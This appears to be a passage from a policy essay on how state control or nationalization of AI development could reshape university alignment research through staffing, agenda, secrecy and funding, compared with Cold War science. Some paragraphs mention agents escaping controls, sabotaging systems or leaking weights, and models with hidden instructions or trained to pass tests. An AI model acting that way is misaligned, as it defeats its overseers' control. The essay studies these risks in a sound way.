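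Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that national security agencies would in effect take over AI development by about 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, much as physicists had moved to Los Alamos.

Critics of the forecast answer that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, and no government moved those industries to a secret site. Most military technology comes from open industry, with secrets only in the last few steps of production. If AI is similar, the government will classify its own uses of AI but not the models, and academics will lose little. But a frontier model can be dangerous before those last steps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in widely used codes while still in testing, and the Trump administration asked companies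 to pause that work.

A full Manhattan Project for AI would also be hard to staff and protect. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the RAND Corporation's five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop spy agencies that can put more than 1,000 people on one target. Meeting that level would probably require guarded data centers with no internet connection and checks on every hardware supplier.

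Other forecasters therefore expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control while shareholders still own the companies. The government could require reports on large training runs and security clearances for some staff, station inspectors in company offices, or decide which models are released. An academic who wants to study a model might notice little difference between this and government ownership.

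Parts of such a system exist. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order also created classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*). Officials finished the testing rules in August but had not published them by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

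Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies take part voluntarily and that the order gives officials no power to block a release. Officials may have more influence in practice. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He names no sources for this, but a company that wants government contracts might well agree to a request it could legally refuse. The NSA has a key role in the testing, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

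In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA. Still, the administration says it prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President JD Vance repeated this in September when the White House presented an accord with the industry (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

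The Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds the use of AI in science, not the secret development of frontier models. It began in November 2025 and joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the department's laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. The department does have the sites and experience for a secret project, if the government ever wants one, because it inherited Los Alamos and Livermore from the Atomic Energy Commission.

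Proposals for public ownership come mainly from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to give the government half of the major AI companies, a stake worth about $7 trillion, according to Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), saying that billionaires should not control something so dangerous. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that people demand central control of every powerful new technology, always for the same reasons.

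Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed banning superintelligence and pausing work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. A ban would stop the race that a Manhattan Project is supposed to win, but the bill would also let one department decide which advanced AI can go ahead.

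| Form of state control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national program modeled on the Manhattan Project | Proposed |
| Government ownership of half or all of the AI companies | Proposed |
| A ban on superintelligence and federal approval of advanced AI | Proposed |
| Voluntary government tests of unreleased models, with classified benchmarks | Exists |
| A federal AI task force under the Director of National Intelligence | Exists |
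| The Genesis Mission | Exists, but for using AI in science |

### Loss of people

The closest historical case is the NSA's hiring of mathematicians. Suppose a state project hired alignment researchers from universities at the same rate, 30 to 40 a year. If universities worldwide have about 300 full-time alignment researchers, the project would take this share of them every year:

- 30 ÷ 300 = 10 percent at the low end
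- 40 ÷ 300 = 13 percent at the high end

The NSA's hires equaled only about 2 percent of new American doctorates in mathematics, but that is a share of newcomers, while the figures for alignment are shares of the whole field. To compare shares of newcomers, suppose university alignment research grows by 21 percent a year, like the wider field of AI safety. It would gain 63 researchers in a year, and the project's hires would equal 48 to 63 percent of that number. To keep its hires to 2 percent, the project could hire only about one person a year.

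The number of university researchers matters a great deal but is very uncertain. In the table below, the field is assumed to grow by 21 percent each year and then lose 35 people to the project.

| Researchers now | Share hired in the first year | After five years without the project | After five years with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23% | 390 | 120 |
| 300 | 12% | 780 | 510 |
| 600 | 6% | 1,560 | 1,290 |

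A field of 300 researchers would keep growing but end up about a third smaller than it would have been without the departures. A field of 150 would shrink. The threshold is about 167 researchers, where 21 percent growth adds 35 people, the same number that leave. A smaller field would lose more people than it gained, leaving fewer to train the next students.

These figures probably overstate the harm to universities, because companies would have hired many of the same people. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went to a company or a university in 2024, about 65 percent went to a company. If the project's recruits would have split the same way, about 12 of the 35 would otherwise have worked at a university, and a field of 300 would reach about 690 in five years instead of 510.

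The larger loss might come from company researchers no longer sharing their work. Many who left universities for companies still publish and speak at conferences, but a state project that absorbed their teams could end this even if it hired no professors. Something similar happened on a small scale at IBM, where researchers kept a code-breaking method secret for years after consulting the NSA.

Citizenship would limit who could join. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China, though the estimate covers all of AI and the share in alignment may differ. AI Frontiers also notes that a standard background check can take months or years. If the project hired only citizens, many foreign researchers would stay in open research but could not see or collaborate on the secret work. The government can relax such rules when it wants someone badly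 enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor for the bomb program in 1942.

Recruits could also turn the project down. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Mathematicians who wanted to work on secret codes had almost no employer to choose but the NSA, while alignment researchers can choose among several rich companies. They would lose that choice if the project took over the companies.

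AI agents could reduce the number of people the project needs. They already do part of alignment research, and a government with a huge data center could run thousands of them. Instead of hiring 40 new researchers a year, it might then want only a few experts to direct and check the agents. Losing those few could still hurt the field if they were the professors who train other researchers.

### A changed agenda

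The Navy paid oceanographers to study how sound travels through the sea, while hardly anyone studied how it affects whales. A state AI project would also favor some subjects over others. The government's tests of unreleased models concentrate on hacking. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump told agencies in a June 2026 memo to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Researchers could therefore expect grants for stopping an AI agent from escaping its controls, sabotaging a computer system or leaking its own weights.

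All of this would be useful, but an agency has less reason to pay for research that might limit its own power. Some questions might therefore get little money, such as whether a model should refuse an unlawful order from the official in charge of it, or how Congress or a foreign government could check that a secret model has no hidden instructions to favor the people who trained it.

The government's interests are closer to alignment than the Navy's were to marine biology. A navy can sink submarines without understanding whales, but a government that relies on AI needs the AI to do what it is told. Companies already influence the research agenda through their grants and their choice of which models to share, so a state project might replace their biases with the government's.

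Rapid growth could also narrow the field, even if officials chose no topics. When physics classes grew after World War II, American professors cut discussion of what quantum mechanics means and assigned more calculations. If alignment programs tripled in size in a few years, supervisors might assign projects that are easy to score, such as raising a model's result on a test, and leave aside whether the test measures the right thing.

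Researchers with cheap projects would find it easier to ignore the government's wishes, as pure mathematicians did in the 1950s. Theorists need little equipment, and AI agents have made some experiments affordable too. But the companies that rent out these agents decide what researchers may use them for. Anthropic, for example, has barred customers from using Claude to find new attacks on common codes. If a state project controlled the best agents, officials could influence what academics study by deciding which tasks the agents refuse, a power the Navy didn't have over oceanographers who worked with pencil and paper.

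### Closure of data and models

Cryptography is the closest precedent, because the government kept both the codes and the methods of breaking them from people without a clearance. Outsiders overcame this secrecy by working out the mathematics again themselves. Oceanographers could, at least in principle, measure the sea floor again, and the waves from a Soviet nuclear test reached Sweden without Moscow's consent.

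An AI model is different because it exists only as a set of files. An academic who has neither the files nor a way to send the model questions cannot study it. Training a similar model would cost far more than any university can pay, and the result might behave differently. So if the government made its models secret, it would hide the object of the research as well as the results. None of the other fields had this problem to the same degree, and it is the main reason to expect secrecy to harm alignment research more than it harmed them.

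The classified benchmarks are an early example. If officials find that a model is safe to release, academics cannot repeat the test or argue that it measured the wrong thing. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and a detailed test of hacking ability could teach people to hack. But officials could publish how they chose the tasks and how often the model succeeded without publishing the tasks.

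Congress could restrict much more research. If it passed a law for AI as strict as the Atomic Energy Act was for nuclear weapons, a student who discovered something important in a public model might not be allowed to publish it. The 1985 directive that protects fundamental research would not protect the student, because it allows restrictions set by law.

Open-weight models make complete closure unlikely, and many of the best come from China. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are close to the frontier and widely used in the United States, and that American companies offer nothing competitive at the same price. An American student can now download a Chinese model and examine all its weights, whereas American geologists during the Cold War had no such access to the Soviet navy's charts.

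Academics cannot count on always having free access to Chinese models. The committee describes the free release of weights as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that Chinese developers have begun to make money from it. The developers could keep their next models private, or Washington could restrict the use of Chinese models at universities that take federal money. The committee also warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, so an alignment method that works on them might fail on an American model. The report recommends building an American alternative, which would help academics if it came with open weights.

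Open models could also fall further behind in ability, even if their lag in time stays the same. Suppose the best open-weight model matches what the secret project had a year earlier. If AI agents then double the project's pace, as METR estimates they have roughly done at Anthropic for some tasks, a one-year lag will cover twice as much progress as before.

### Dependence on one funder

American geodesists relied on the Defense Department to fund most of their university research. University alignment researchers have more funders to choose from, but a generous state project could quickly make them similarly dependent, even if no other funder left.

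Suppose all the other funders together give $50 million a year, and the government adds $150 million. The field then has four times as much money, 75 percent of it from the government. Universities hire staff and admit students on that basis, and within a few years they depend on the new grants. The other funders might also cut back because the problem seems to be taken care of. Economists have found that defense research money usually leads companies to spend more on their own research, but charities may not react the same way.

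A state AI project could plausibly spend enough to drain or reshape alignment research. The Alignment Project gave £27 million (about $35 million) in its first round. The average Genesis Mission project received about $18 million ($5 billion ÷ 278), roughly half of that entire round. The federal government could become the largest funder of university alignment research by spending a small part of one science program's budget on it.

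Researchers can also depend on one source for access to models or equipment. A professor might have grants from three charities and still need the government's permission to run an experiment on a frontier model. More grants would not solve this, because no other funder would have the model. Oceanographers were in a similar position when the Navy paid for the ships. A biologist with civilian money could not study the deep sea if the only submersible was busy with Navy work.

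### The funder's exit

When the Defense Department withdrew from university geodesy in the early 1990s, some officials seem to have thought that geodesists had solved all the important problems. Similarly, a few years without a serious accident might convince officials that current alignment methods are good enough. They might also decide that AI agents can do the remaining research inside the project, or lose interest after an election.

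Most researchers would have little trouble finding other jobs, since companies pay AI experts very well. Universities would have more trouble, because a department cannot keep a doctoral program going without professors and grants. At Ohio State, the number of graduate students in geodesy fell from 92 to 25 over nearly 30 years.

The damage would probably show sooner than it did in geodesy. Geodesists who had trained in the 1980s stayed in their jobs for decades, which hid the shortage, but knowledge of AI models goes out of date in a few years. An agency that stopped supporting university research in 2030 might find by 2035 that few people outside the project understood the current models well enough to check the project's work.

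Budget cuts hurt seismologists less than geodesists because other agencies cared about earthquakes. Alignment researchers could also turn to other funders. AI companies need reliable products, charities worry about catastrophe, and Britain, Canada and Australia already support the research. Their money would help most if it arrived before the American government withdrew its own, while the research groups still existed.

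### Would secrecy make outside research irrelevant?

Some people in the field expect a secret project to make most outside alignment research useless. They argue that whether a method works depends on how developers train the model, and companies already reveal only part of this. A government racing against China would reveal even less. Academics would keep fixing the problems of old models without knowing which problems the new ones have. Project staff who could correct them would not be allowed to, and might be too busy to read their papers.

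A method that worked on small open-weight models failed when Anthropic tried it on a commercial one, which supports this view. A university team that had tested only the small models would have thought the method worked.

But secrecy would not stop project staff from reading every open paper and trying the ideas on secret models. The NSA and GCHQ could learn from academic cryptographers in this way, and the academics thought of digital signatures, which GCHQ's inventors do not seem to have done. Some alignment fixes developed on one model have also worked on models several times larger. Outsiders can also be useful without inventing anything. University seismologists helped the public mainly by showing that official claims about Soviet tests were weak.

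The comparison with cryptography is limited because mathematics is the same inside and outside the NSA, while a secret model may be unlike any public one. Researchers who study how particular models behave would therefore lose the most, and theorists the least. Much would depend on whether someone inside the project tested the first group's methods and told them which had worked. Even a one-word reply would help, just as it helped American mathematicians when Soviet visitors told them which old papers to read.

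### Could the government support alignment as it supported seismology?

A more hopeful view is that a state project could do for alignment what Vela Uniform did for seismology, with generous budgets, shared instruments and mostly public results. Alignment researchers are short of computing power and access to models, and a government could supply both. It could give universities a shared data center and a set of research models, which no company has a strong reason to fund. The set could include copies saved at many points during training, so that students could see when bad behavior first appears.

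The obvious objection is that openness suited the Pentagon's purpose in seismology, because a test ban needed evidence that other countries would trust. Openness would work against a project meant to beat China. A frontier model would also be a prime target for spies, unlike a seismometer, which cannot be turned into a bomb. According to AI Frontiers, anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights. Even without that access, outsiders can learn part of a model's design by asking it enough questions, as researchers have done with an OpenAI model.

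Supporters can answer that alignment research rarely requires handing over the model. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report on security levels, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not need direct access to the full frontier model's weights. An outside researcher could send in an experiment and receive the results. The government might also eventually want other countries to trust it. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would need ways to check that the other was complying, and each would be more likely to trust methods that its own scientists had tested.

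It is hard to say which purpose would dominate, and the two could coexist. The Air Force kept its own detection network and its formula for Soviet explosions secret the whole time ARPA was paying for open stations. A government could likewise hide its best models and still pay for open research on weaker ones. That would be much better for universities than nothing, but they still couldn't check the models that matter most.

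### Design choices that would protect outside research

Anyone who set up a state project could reduce these harms, mostly at some cost in security or speed.

The most important choice is what to make secret. Officials could classify weights, training methods and dangerous abilities, such as new ways to break encryption, but let researchers publish methods for detecting deception, testing models and supervising AI agents. If officials decided this before awarding a grant, as the 1985 directive requires for federally funded work, researchers would know what they could publish. The line will sometimes be hard to draw, because a better understanding of how a model learns can make it both safer and more capable. AI models also learn from published text, so a detailed paper on how to catch a lying model could end up in the next model's training data. Researchers could keep the exact test questions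 private and publish the rest.

Secrecy should also expire unless someone renews it. The wartime patents suggest that secrecy does less lasting harm when it is short. AI models become outdated so quickly that a project could perhaps release some weights after two or three years, once open models have caught up and the security risk is smaller.

Outside access could work like time on a telescope or a particle accelerator:

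1. A researcher sends the project a short proposal and the code for an experiment.
2. Staff check that the code cannot copy the weights or reveal dangerous information.
3. The experiment runs on the secret model inside the guarded data center.
4. Reviewers have a fixed time, such as 30 days, to remove secrets from the results.
5. The researcher publishes the rest and says where the reviewers made cuts.

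Without the last step, reviewers could hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. METR already has the right to say when Anthropic removes evidence from its reports. Researchers should also be able to appeal to a panel that the project does not control. The cryptographers' voluntary review system in the 1980s had such a panel, and the NSA chose only a minority of its members.

Under this arrangement, outsiders could not explore a model freely, and interpretability researchers often find things by looking around without a plan. A few academics with clearances could do that work inside the project for part of the year, as JASON's members did, and then return to their students. The project would have to let them keep publishing on other subjects. It should not rely on them as its only critics, because they may hesitate to criticize an agency that can revoke the clearances they need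 for their work.

Having several funders would make the field harder to steer and less likely to collapse. At least one should have no part in building frontier models, so that it can pay for research on whether the project itself is safe. The government could also promise to reduce its grants slowly. To end a $10 million-a-year program, it could pay $7.5 million, $5 million and $2.5 million over the next three years. That would cost $15 million more than stopping at once, but it would let many doctoral students finish and give their professors time to find other funding.

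Foreign researchers need a way to take part that does not require a security clearance. The government could let them run approved experiments from abroad or study older models, and it could keep grants for open work free of citizenship rules. Vela's managers welcomed foreign researchers, even though the program existed to detect Soviet nuclear tests.
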